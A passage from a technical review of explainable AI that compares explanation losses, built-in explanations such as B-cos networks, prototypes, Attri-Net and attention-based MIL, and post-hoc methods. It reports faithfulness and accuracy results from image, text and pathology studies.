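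To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels from the hottest to the coldest in the explanation map, and in the reverse order. If the map is faithful, the predicted category should change early when the hottest pixels go first and late when the coldest go first. The score is the difference between the two orders, with the early steps counting most. No loss improved it reliably. For ResNet18, Invariance and Alignment raised it in some settings, mostly for gradient maps, while Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the garment 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and the preference for the garment but lowered the faithfulness score for all six explanation methods.

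A map's faithfulness can fall even as the network relies more on the garment. The map of a network that relies on the corner patch can be highly faithful because it only has to mark one small square. After a partial correction, the network may use both the garment and the patch, which is harder for a map to rank correctly. Dembinsky and colleagues report that, with the combined losses and the strongest patch shortcut, accuracy, the preference for the garment and the share of heat on the garment all improved, but the faithfulness scores fell. They suggest that training had moved the maps further towards the garment than it had moved the decisions.

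### The appeal to Goodhart's law

Dembinsky and colleagues attribute the gap between maps and decisions to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. In an ordinary classifier, heat falls on the garment only because of the classifier's own computation, so it is at least weak evidence that the garment matters. An explanation loss also trains the map to highlight the garment, so heat may appear there whether or not the decision depends on it.

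This can happen with gradients if, for example, the score depends on whether the corner patch is red or blue and jumps halfway between the two colours. In every training image the patch is fully red or fully blue, so a slight change in its colour has no effect and the gradient there is zero. Invariance therefore detects no heat on the patch, even though switching its colour would reverse the prediction. The experiments don't show that the networks learned to do this, but it would fit the weaker improvement in the occlusion maps, since covering the patch would reveal its influence.

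The law is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that every such loss fails. Ross and colleagues' penalty on gradients closed almost all of the gap caused by the grey squares. But a developer who has trained for agreement with a rationale can no longer use that agreement to check whether training worked.

### Maps of brain tumours

Medical images show a similar gap, even when the loss uses no outlines. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. This loss compares the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped image with the original map, cropped or flipped in the same way. For image i in a batch it is

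loss for image i = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢᵢ is the cosine similarity between the two maps of image i, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the transformed original map of image i and the map of another transformed image j, and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. Suppose a batch has three images and the two maps of the first have a similarity of 0.9. If the maps of the other two transformed images each have a similarity of 0.5 to the first image's transformed original map, the loss is 0.64. If those similarities are 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34. The loss is therefore lower when maps move with the image and differ between images. A map that follows a hospital's marker could also give a low loss, because the marker moves with the image.

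The team trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
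| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness scores changed in different directions. The scores for individual tumour types were no more consistent. For meningiomas, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

This is good evidence that better overlap does not necessarily mean better faithfulness, but weak evidence that the loss made deletion scores worse. The overall changes in insertion and deletion scores were smaller than the standard deviation across the five groups of patients, which was about 0.07. The team also used a single random seed, so the results do not show how much a repeated training run would differ. The loss targets consistency under cropping and flipping, but the team illustrated this consistency with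 examples and did not measure it.

The results for pituitary tumours show that accuracy can be high when overlap is low. With the consistency loss, the networks classified 94.26% of these slices correctly, but the hottest point of the map lay on the tumour in only 12.67%. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that other cues in this dataset, such as the choice of slice and the anatomy it shows, can reveal the tumour type. Maps that highlight areas outside the tumour may therefore correctly show what the networks rely on.

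The mixed result does not hold for every loss on Grad-CAM maps. Hundal and colleagues, for example, found that CAMAL improved both insertion and deletion scores.

### The earlier finding on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that a classifier's saliency maps and its decisions can improve separately. They had expected a classifier that generalises well to also have a saliency map that highlights the right anatomy.

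In one task, the networks had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with one of the two labels came from a single source, and the test images reversed this pattern. The rationale was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In another task, pneumonia was correlated in training with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the test images reversed this correlation. The rationale there was the set of boxes that marked the disease.

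The team compared several ways of using these regions. GradMask penalises gradients outside the region. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the region and penalises any difference between the scrambled image's features and the original's. The simplest method trains only on scrambled images. The table shows the AUC on the test images and the overlap between the gradient map and the region.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
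|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The ordinary pneumonia network scored far below chance because the shortcut it had learned now led to the wrong answer. ActDiff raised the AUC by 0.48, although the overlap between the network's maps and the region fell slightly. GradMask gave the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than chance. On the heart task, the networks trained on scrambled images had the highest average AUC, although their maps overlapped the region slightly less than those of ordinary networks.

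One reason, Viviano and colleagues suggest, is that even if useful detail appeared only inside the region during training, the network's filters can respond to similar patterns outside it at test time. A map may therefore highlight the shoulder even though the network never learned to use the shoulder as a shortcut.

Hiding the surroundings can also reduce performance. When pneumonia had no link to the direction of the X-ray, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76, ActDiff 0.60 and training on scrambled images alone 0.50. Sufficiency avoids the most extreme version of this problem because it adds the cut-out images to the ordinary ones instead of replacing them. The X-ray study had small datasets and extreme reversals, so Viviano and colleagues do not claim that maps and generalisation are unrelated in every setting.

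### When explanation losses help

The best evidence for these losses comes from a task where the rationale can be derived from physics. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface had moved. Fracture mechanics predicts the stress around a crack tip, so the team could calculate where the useful information lies without human annotation. The loss pulled explanations from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, towards the region of high stress. For comparison, the team trained other networks with deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image.

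The team trained ten networks for each target. "Reliability" in the table is the share of outputs with exactly one connected region, measured on the experiment that differed most from the training data. The deletion scores (lower is better) are for maps from before and after the team introduced the explanation loss.

| Target of the loss | Reliability | Deletion before | Deletion after |
|---|---|---|---|
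| High-stress region, yes or no | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| High-stress region, graded | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One corner, yes or no | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets gave more faithful maps by this measure, and the misleading ones did not. The physical targets also lowered the error on the original experiment's held-out data from 0.72 without guidance to 0.67. If the misleading targets had done equally well, the benefit could have come from the extra loss itself rather than the knowledge in the rationale.

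The evidence on unfamiliar data is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The yes-or-no stress target did best, but the graded version of the same target did worse than no guidance, even though its maps had the best deletion score. Here too, a faithful map did not guarantee a robust network. Reliability also measures only whether the network marks one region, not whether that region lies at the crack tip.

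Ying and colleagues also found that their combined losses helped, improving accuracy by up to 4.7 points on questions with an unfamiliar distribution of answers. The gain disappeared when they trained with random markings, so the human markings contributed to it. Earlier methods for the same task had improved just as much with random markings. On individual questions, plausible explanations were associated with correct answers only when the explanations were also faithful. But once a network's ordinary accuracy was known, its scores on tests of "right reasons", such as accuracy on the marked regions alone, did not help to predict how well it would do on unfamiliar data.

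*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), a broader comparison, similarly found that corrections based on explanations generally beat other methods when data were scarce and shortcuts strong. The most consistent one, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds training images that have been slightly altered to show what would change the network's decision. Like Sufficiency, it changes the training data rather than rewarding a better map. Bender helped invent this method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

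These results limit how far findings from the pasted-clothes dataset generalise. In that dataset, the outline is exact and the shortcut is known, whereas a real lesion may have a vague border and several shortcuts at once. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the crack-tip study as evidence that losses on maps can be useful when the rationale reflects the real cause. But artificial data can make explanation losses look better than they are. Viviano and colleagues found that better maps went with better generalisation in a synthetic task with crosses and a corner box, but not in the X-rays.

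### Losses on a model's own attention

All the explanation losses in this section so far act on post-hoc maps. An attention loss changes weights that the model uses, so it might work better, but the most direct evidence, which comes from text classifiers, is discouraging.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a transformer to classify film reviews and rewarded it for attending to the words that people had marked. They checked whether other attribution methods also gave those words more weight. In the table, a score of 100 means every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, and 50 is chance. Attention rollout combines the attention of all layers, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through the network. The last column gives the F1 score on longer film reviews from another source.

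| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient × input | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Loss on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on the rollout loss | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

The loss on last-layer attention greatly changed the attention map but left the other three measures almost unchanged. Attention in the lower layers also hardly changed, so the network could still use information from unmarked words there. The other attributions are not perfect measures of reliance, but the last row shows that they change when training constrains the whole network. In that case, the network seems to have relied more on the marked words, and its accuracy fell both on these reviews and on those it was trained for.

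Applying the loss to last-layer attention raised the F1 score from 91.0 to 93.1, so an attention loss can improve a classifier without making it rely more on the marked evidence. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the gain came because fewer training runs produced classifiers that did badly on unfamiliar reviews.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested how often such gains occur. They added a loss on last-layer attention to four language models and trained each on 14 tasks, three times per task. Average performance improved in 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Rough confidence intervals from the three runs supported only 5 of BERT's improvements, 3 of Pythia's, 2 of ModernBERT's and none of GPT-Neo's, or 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

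The clearest success was in recognising arguments. BERT's F1 score rose by 14% on new topics but by only 1% on familiar ones. The other three models showed no consistent gain on this task. Kamp and colleagues measured performance, not reliance, so even BERT's gain does not show that it used the marked words. Ying and colleagues tried a loss on attention weights for their picture questions and dropped it after early experiments suggested it was ineffective.

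Unlike these transformers, some image classifiers compute their final score as a weighted sum over patches. In such a classifier, moving attention from the background to the bird changes which features enter the sum. But the bird patches' features can already contain information from the background, as Aniraj and colleagues showed with late masks, and an attention loss does not remove it.

The case for training on images without their backgrounds also applies to attention-based classifiers, because it does not depend on any map, and iFAM's gains from hiding the background early support it. The difficulty with tints applies to these classifiers too. The specific gap between 14 points of heat and 1.6 points of accuracy does not, since Dembinsky and colleagues measured it only for losses on gradient maps, even in their vision transformer. Akter and colleagues' results and the gains from physical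 targets also concern only post-hoc maps. To settle the question for built-in attention, someone would have to train an attention-based image classifier with and without an attention loss on data with known shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts.

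## Do built-in explanations do better than post-hoc ones in direct tests?

Built-in explanations do better in some direct tests, depending on the type of explanation and the post-hoc method it is compared with. Exact contributions often match or beat post-hoc explanations of ordinary models, but attention weights alone usually do worse than the best post-hoc method applied to the same model. Most of the evidence for built-in explanations comes from comparing two different classifiers, so the scores partly reflect differences between them.

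### How B-cos networks compute contributions

A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant. Böhle and colleagues introduced B-cos networks for images in 2022. Their units have no constant and compute

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of ŵ. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit without a constant term. A larger B weakens the response most for inputs that match the weights poorly. If x has length 2, raising B from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.62 when the cosine is 0.9, and from 0.6 to 0.18 when it is 0.3. Training for high scores therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task.

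For any single input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each unit multiplies its input by fixed weights. A chain of such steps collapses into one set of weights W(x):

score = Σᵢ W(x)ᵢ · xᵢ

Each term is the contribution of one pixel or word, and the terms add up exactly to the score. But W(x) changes with the input, so removing a word may not lower the score by exactly that word's contribution. Only experiments can measure the difference.

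### B-cos language models

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converted BERT, a widely used language model, into a B-cos model and tested it on sorting news by topic, judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. The paper compared the B-cos model's contributions with six kinds of explanation for an ordinary BERT, including attention weights, LIME, DecompX and Shapley values estimated by sampling. It also applied these six methods to a BERT trained with Saloss, an auxiliary loss meant to make explanations more faithful.

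One measure was comprehensiveness, the drop in the classifier's confidence when the words ranked most important are removed. Another was a text version of the Grid Pointing Game, which joins passages from different classes and measures how much of the positive attribution for each class falls on the passage from that class. In the table, higher is better, and "best" means the best method for each column.

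| Model and explanation | Comprehensiveness: news | Reviews | Hate speech | Pointing: news | Reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, best post-hoc | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Saloss BERT, attention | 34.7 | 27.6 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Saloss BERT, best post-hoc | 59.4 | 65.4 | 58.7 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| B-cos BERT, own contributions | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

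B-cos BERT scores an average of 14 points higher than ordinary BERT in comprehensiveness, but only 5 points higher than Saloss BERT. An auxiliary loss can therefore close about two-thirds of the gap even though the explanations remain post-hoc. Saloss BERT's attention weights score higher in comprehensiveness than gradient times input on all three tasks, but much lower than the best post-hoc method on the same model.

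Wang and colleagues call the B-cos explanations consistently more faithful, but their tables contain exceptions. Sampled Shapley values did slightly better in the pointing game on film reviews. On hate speech with RoBERTa, a related model, sampled Shapley values applied to the Saloss version reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8, compared with 51.3 for the B-cos version.

Another experiment on hate speech helps separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation. The team computed linear contributions for the ordinary BERT too, and gradient times input for the B-cos model.

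| Model | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | Gradient × input | 19.2 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary BERT | Linear contributions | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| B-cos BERT | Gradient × input | 44.9 | 53.6 |
| B-cos BERT | Linear contributions | 59.7 | 77.6 |

For the ordinary BERT, the linear contributions do about as well as the best of the six methods. Switching to the B-cos model adds another 15 points of comprehensiveness. Within the B-cos model, the built-in contributions easily beat gradient times input, but that was the weakest of the six methods on the ordinary BERT for this task. That comparison left out stronger methods such as sampled Shapley values, so it does not show that the built-in explanation is the best one available for a B-cos model.

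Part of the advantage also depends on the measure. B-cos BERT trains with a version of cross-entropy that treats each class separately. Training with the usual version instead lowered comprehensiveness from 59.7 to 49.2 but slightly improved sufficiency and the pointing score.

A built-in explanation can also do worse than post-hoc ones. On the hate-speech task, Wang and colleagues tested a model that selects a rationale and then predicts from it, trained using words that people had marked. Its comprehensiveness was 36.1, below the 44.9 of the best post-hoc method on the ordinary BERT.

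B-cos BERT gave better explanations than ordinary BERT, but it was also more biased against posts containing the word "black". Of the test posts with that word, 49% were labelled "toxic" in the dataset. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, while B-cos BERT did so for 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues point out that the explanations make such a bias easier to detect.

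### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tested image classifiers on computer-drawn birds. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The program can redraw a bird without a part, such as its beak, leaving no grey square or other artificial hole. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the classifiers had already been trained on this kind of image.

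The benchmark has three main scores, each from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is high if the explanation marks the parts that the prediction needs and leaves out irrelevant ones.
- Correctness compares the attribution of each part with the drop in the score when the program removes that part. It rescales their rank correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation.
- Contrastivity is high if explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

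The table shows some of the 24 combinations of classifier and explanation. RISE is a post-hoc method that repeatedly hides random regions of the image.

| Classifier | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
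| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |

BagNet, which adds up scores from small image regions, had the best average. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that processes regions separately suits an explanation that scores them separately. Grad-CAM on VGG16 came close. Its correctness was 0.75 on VGG16 but only 0.55 on ResNet-50, so the choice of ordinary network mattered more than the small difference between BagNet and the best post-hoc results. RISE, a post-hoc method, had the highest correctness of all when applied to the vision transformer.

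The B-cos network averaged 0.82 over the three scores, compared with 0.81 for integrated gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. Retraining some of the models changed their averages by up to 0.04, so the two are effectively tied, although B-cos was clearly ahead on correctness. The B-cos network also depended more on the background. For 13% of the background objects, removing the object lowered the score by at least 5%, which almost never happened with the ordinary ResNet-50.

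On the same transformer, attention rollout scored higher on correctness than the post-hoc methods integrated gradients (0.65) and Grad-CAM (0.70). However, rollout produces the same map for every class, so Hesse and colleagues could not measure its contrastivity. They counted the missing score as zero, which reduced its average to 0.52 and made rollout look like one of the worst explanations overall.

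### Do prototypes look like what they match?

ProtoPNet, a prototype network, did badly despite classifying 94% of the birds correctly. It compares patches of an image with prototypes, which are patches from the training images, then multiplies each similarity by a weight for the class and adds up the results to get the class score. The intended explanation is that a bird belongs to a species because its wing looks like the wing in a prototype. The weighted similarities add up exactly to the score, but the network measures similarity between deep features, and two patches with similar features may look quite different to a person.

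Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes and found that only 510 shared a bird part with their prototype. Of all the patches, 26.3% touched no part of the bird and 18.5% contained four or five different parts, so many were not the small, recognisable details that the explanation is supposed to show. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, these explanations have nativeness but fail on interpretation.

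The correctness score of 0.24 is less conclusive. It corresponds to a rank correlation of about −0.5, so the parts with the most attribution tended to matter least. But to calculate it, Hesse and colleagues had to convert prototypes into scores for each part by crediting everything inside the box around a matched patch. They acknowledge that there may be no single correct conversion and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation. The check of the patches does not depend on this conversion, although it assumes that people would not find a beak and a wing similar.

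### Attri-Net: a separate map for each disease

Attri-Net, a classifier for chest X-rays, uses a different kind of built-in map. In Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, a generator network produces a map M for each finding. Adding M to the X-ray x should give a realistic X-ray without that finding. If the patient has an enlarged heart, for example, the map should contain the changes that would make the heart look normal. The model averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 100 values, and classifies from these alone:

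score = Σᵤ wᵤ mᵤ

The explanation consists of the positive products wᵤ mᵤ. Four loss terms shape the maps:

- The classification loss rewards maps from which the model can predict the finding.
- The adversarial loss uses a second network that tries to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones without the finding. The generator's loss is low when the second network fails.
- The sparsity loss penalises the total size of the changes, and counts twice as much for X-rays without the finding.
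- The centre loss pulls each map towards the average map for X-rays with or without the finding.

An optional fifth term, the guidance loss, is the share of the map that lies outside a marked region. For X-rays without a marked region, the team used the combined area of the boxes radiologists had drawn for the same finding on other X-rays.

Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net with a B-cos network and with five post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. One of the five, Gifsplanation, generates altered versions of the X-ray. To measure class sensitivity, they arranged the maps of four X-rays in a grid, with only one X-ray showing the finding, and calculated the share of attribution that fell on that one, so chance is 0.25. Disease sensitivity, also called relevance mass, is the share of attribution that falls inside the marked region. The table shows the comparison on one dataset,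 ChestX-ray8, and an experiment that added the loss terms one at a time.

| Model and explanation | Class sensitivity | Disease sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SHAP | 0.434 | 0.278 |
| ResNet-50, Gifsplanation | 0.688 | 0.178 |
| B-cos network | 0.276 | 0.235 |
| Attri-Net, classification loss only | 0.436 | 0.200 |
| + adversarial loss | 0.665 | 0.211 |
| + sparsity loss | 0.954 | 0.178 |
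| + centre loss | 0.951 | 0.158 |
| + guidance loss | 0.965 | 0.327 |

When trained with only the classification loss, Attri-Net has the same class sensitivity as SHAP on the ordinary network, so its advantage over SHAP comes entirely from the auxiliary losses. The architecture still matters because it produces the maps that those losses act on. The guidance loss also raised disease sensitivity much more in Attri-Net than in the B-cos network, where sensitivity rose only from 0.235 to 0.247.

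Attri-Net's losses reward nearly the same properties that the two scores measure. The sparsity loss pushes the maps of X-rays without the finding towards blank, which class sensitivity also rewards. The guidance loss rewards attribution inside the marked area. Without guidance, Attri-Net located disease less well than SHAP on two of the three datasets. Neither score measures faithfulness, and the study had no deletion test.

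The way the team computed the map may also have mattered. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version of the model, whose class sensitivity on ChestX-ray8 was 0.616, barely above Gifsplanation's 0.582. For the later version, the team changed how they computed the map and also switched to the official test images, so the effect of each change is unclear.

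In one experiment, the team added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly visible in Attri-Net's average map for this finding, revealing the shortcut. After training with guidance, the text almost disappeared from the most strongly highlighted areas. This is weaker evidence that the model had stopped using the text, because the generator takes the whole X-ray as input and could respond to the text by drawing changes over the heart. Testing the guided model on X-rays with and without the text would show whether it still uses the text.

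### Attention and relevance propagation on the same slides

In the fairest comparison of attention with post-hoc methods, a pathology study called *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) explained the same trained models with attention and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method. One model was the standard attention model for slides, and the other was a transformer, for which they used attention rollout as the attention method. The tasks were finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, detecting the virus HPV in head and neck tumours, and predicting TP53 gene mutations.

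As LRP passes the score back through the network, it treats the attention weights as constants. If Rₖ is the relevance of feature k in the weighted sum, patch u receives

Rᵤₖ = Rₖ × aᵤ Aᵤₖ / Σᵥ aᵥ Aᵥₖ

If the last layer is linear, Rₖ equals wₖ Σᵥ aᵥ Aᵥₖ, so the sum cancels. Summing over the features of patch u then gives aᵤ (w · Aᵤ), the exact contribution that SAP-ViT and the X-ray classifier with attention provide. In this case, the post-hoc method and the built-in contributions give the same explanation, which differs from the attention weights alone.

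Hense and colleagues removed the patches of each correctly classified slide, from most to least important, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area indicates a better explanation. These models accept any number of patches, so a slide with patches removed is a less unnatural input than a photograph with holes.

| Model | Order of removal | Lymph nodes | Lung cancer type | HPV | TP53 |
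|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention model | Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Attention model | LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | Random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Transformer | Attention rollout | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transformer | LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

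LRP, a post-hoc method, beat attention in all eight cases, and each case compared the two on the same model. For HPV, attention was hardly better than a random order. But on the transformer, integrated gradients, another post-hoc method, was close to random and did worse than attention on all four tasks.

Two members of the team, Klauschen and Müller, had helped invent LRP. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* also notes that LRP's results depend on the rule chosen for passing relevance back, and that LRP is still used on slides only in research.

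Part of the difference arises because attention has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. One tumour slide contained a region with evidence for HPV and a larger region with evidence against it, and the transformer wrongly classified the slide as HPV-negative. The LRP map showed the two regions in different colours, which explained the error.

### Which digits count as evidence?

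Hense and colleagues also designed tests in which the evidence is known. The model receives a collection of handwritten digits whose label depends on which digits are present. In one task, the four classes are "contains an 8", "contains a 9", "contains both" and "contains neither". In another, the model must decide whether the collection contains two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4. A good explanation ranks digits that support the class highest and digits that count against it lowest, and a perfect score is 1.

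On the standard attention model, LRP scored 0.91 in the four-class task and 0.77 in the consecutive-number task, while attention scored 0.53 and 0.61. Additive MIL, the built-in design of Javed and colleagues, scored 0.79 and 0.71 with its exact contributions. Scoring below LRP does not mean that these contributions were less faithful, because the additive model was also the worse classifier, with an AUC of 0.77 in the consecutive-number task compared with 0.88 for the attention model. A faithful explanation of a model that has not learned the rule should differ from the rule.

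Hense and colleagues left the additive model out of the slide tests, partly because they consider its explanations faithful by design. The removal test would still have been informative, because the softmax redistributes attention among the remaining patches when some are removed.

### An attention loss compared with a post-hoc method

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, used two of these digit tasks to test whether an auxiliary attention loss improves the attention map. During training, their model has a second attention map, called counterfactual, that feeds the same final classifier. The total loss is

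classification loss + α × difference loss + λ × distance loss

The difference loss falls as the main map gives the correct class a larger lead than the counterfactual map does. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 if the leads are equal and 0.13 if the main map's lead is 2 points larger. The distance loss keeps the two maps similar before the softmax, so the difference in leads has to come from small changes in attention. The main map should then highlight evidence for the class, and the counterfactual map should highlight evidence against it.

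The post-hoc baseline runs the standard model on each digit separately and records the prediction. The table gives one score for finding only the supporting digits and another for finding both supporting and opposing digits. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Model and explanation | Supporting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive numbers | Standard, attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Consecutive numbers | Standard, post-hoc | 78.5 | 78.5 |
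| Consecutive numbers | CAR-MIL, attention | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Four classes | Standard, attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Four classes | Standard, post-hoc | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Four classes | CAR-MIL, attention | 86.8 | 89.7 |

In the four-class task, ordinary attention finds the supporting digits almost as well as the post-hoc method. It does much worse only when the score also includes opposing digits, which the team ranked by reversing the attention ranking.

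The loss had mixed effects. In the four-class task, it made no difference to finding the supporting digits, and the post-hoc method remained slightly ahead, although Chraki and colleagues write that CAR-MIL had the highest scores on both tasks. The large gain for both kinds of evidence came from having a second map for the opposing digits. In the consecutive-number task, the main map improved by about 9 points with the loss. But the classifier's AUC also rose from 85.7 to 94.1, so the map may match the rule better because the classifier had learned the rule better.

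Chraki and colleagues did not compare CAR-MIL with LRP, but their scores for ordinary attention are almost identical to those of Hense and colleagues, so the two studies can be roughly compared. For both kinds of evidence, CAR-MIL scored 84.6 in the consecutive-number task, higher than LRP's 77 on the standard attention model. In the four-class task, it scored 89.7, slightly below LRP's 91.

The evidence from real slides is more limited. When the team removed patches, CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, while the standard model's did not. But the team ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two maps and included no post-hoc method. On the lymph-node slides, the match between attention and the marked tumours rose from 93.2 to 94.8 with one version of the distance loss and fell to 91.7 with another.

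*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, March 2026), from the group behind *xMIL*, still stated that researchers had barely investigated the validity of heatmaps for such models.

### Can people use the explanations to spot errors?

Wang and colleagues asked five people to rate explanations of 100 short texts. Each text came with the B-cos explanation and three post-hoc explanations of the ordinary BERT, in random order. The raters found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to human reasoning, and both differences were statistically significant. The ratings are good evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. B-cos models with a larger B highlight fewer words, which probably makes their explanations easier to read.

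The raters did not have to decide whether a prediction was right. *HIVE*, a 2022 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested whether people could do this using explanations from Grad-CAM and from three models with built-in explanations: BagNet, ProtoPNet and another prototype network, ProtoTree. Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations did not differ enough for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. BagNet's high scores on the drawn birds are compatible with this result, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can still look convincing.

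Neither study involved doctors. Sun and colleagues list tests with human users as a crucial step before Attri-Net could enter clinical use.

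## What does a built-in explanation cost, and when is a post-hoc method the better choice?

Developers who want a built-in explanation have to train or fine-tune a model for it. They may also need labels for the evidence and more computing time, and the model may be somewhat less accurate. A post-hoc method avoids most of these drawbacks because it doesn't change the classifier.

### Accuracy

Building explanations into image classifiers has mostly reduced accuracy only slightly. On bird photographs with their original backgrounds, Aniraj and colleagues' iFAM scored about one percentage point lower than the best standard transformer, and most of the networks trained with CAMAL became more accurate. Familiar test images can also exaggerate the drop in accuracy, because shortcuts raise a standard classifier's score on them. When the backgrounds were swapped, iFAM was well ahead.

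The broadest comparisons of interpretable and opaque models use tables of data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. An additive model of this kind has one function for each column of the table:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

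A doctor can plot f₁ to see how much each age adds to the score. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which supports Rudin's argument on the kind of data in her main example.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but compared them only with one another, so their results can help someone choose an interpretable model but not decide whether to use one. In classification, no method was consistently best. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax".

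Neither study settles the question for images and text. Age means the same thing for every patient, so a function of age alone can be informative. But a given pixel may show lung in one X-ray and a rib in the next, so its brightness alone is of almost no use in detecting pneumonia. An image classifier has to combine many pixels to get features worth adding up, and this makes the features hard to trace back to the image.

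### A concept layer in a large language model

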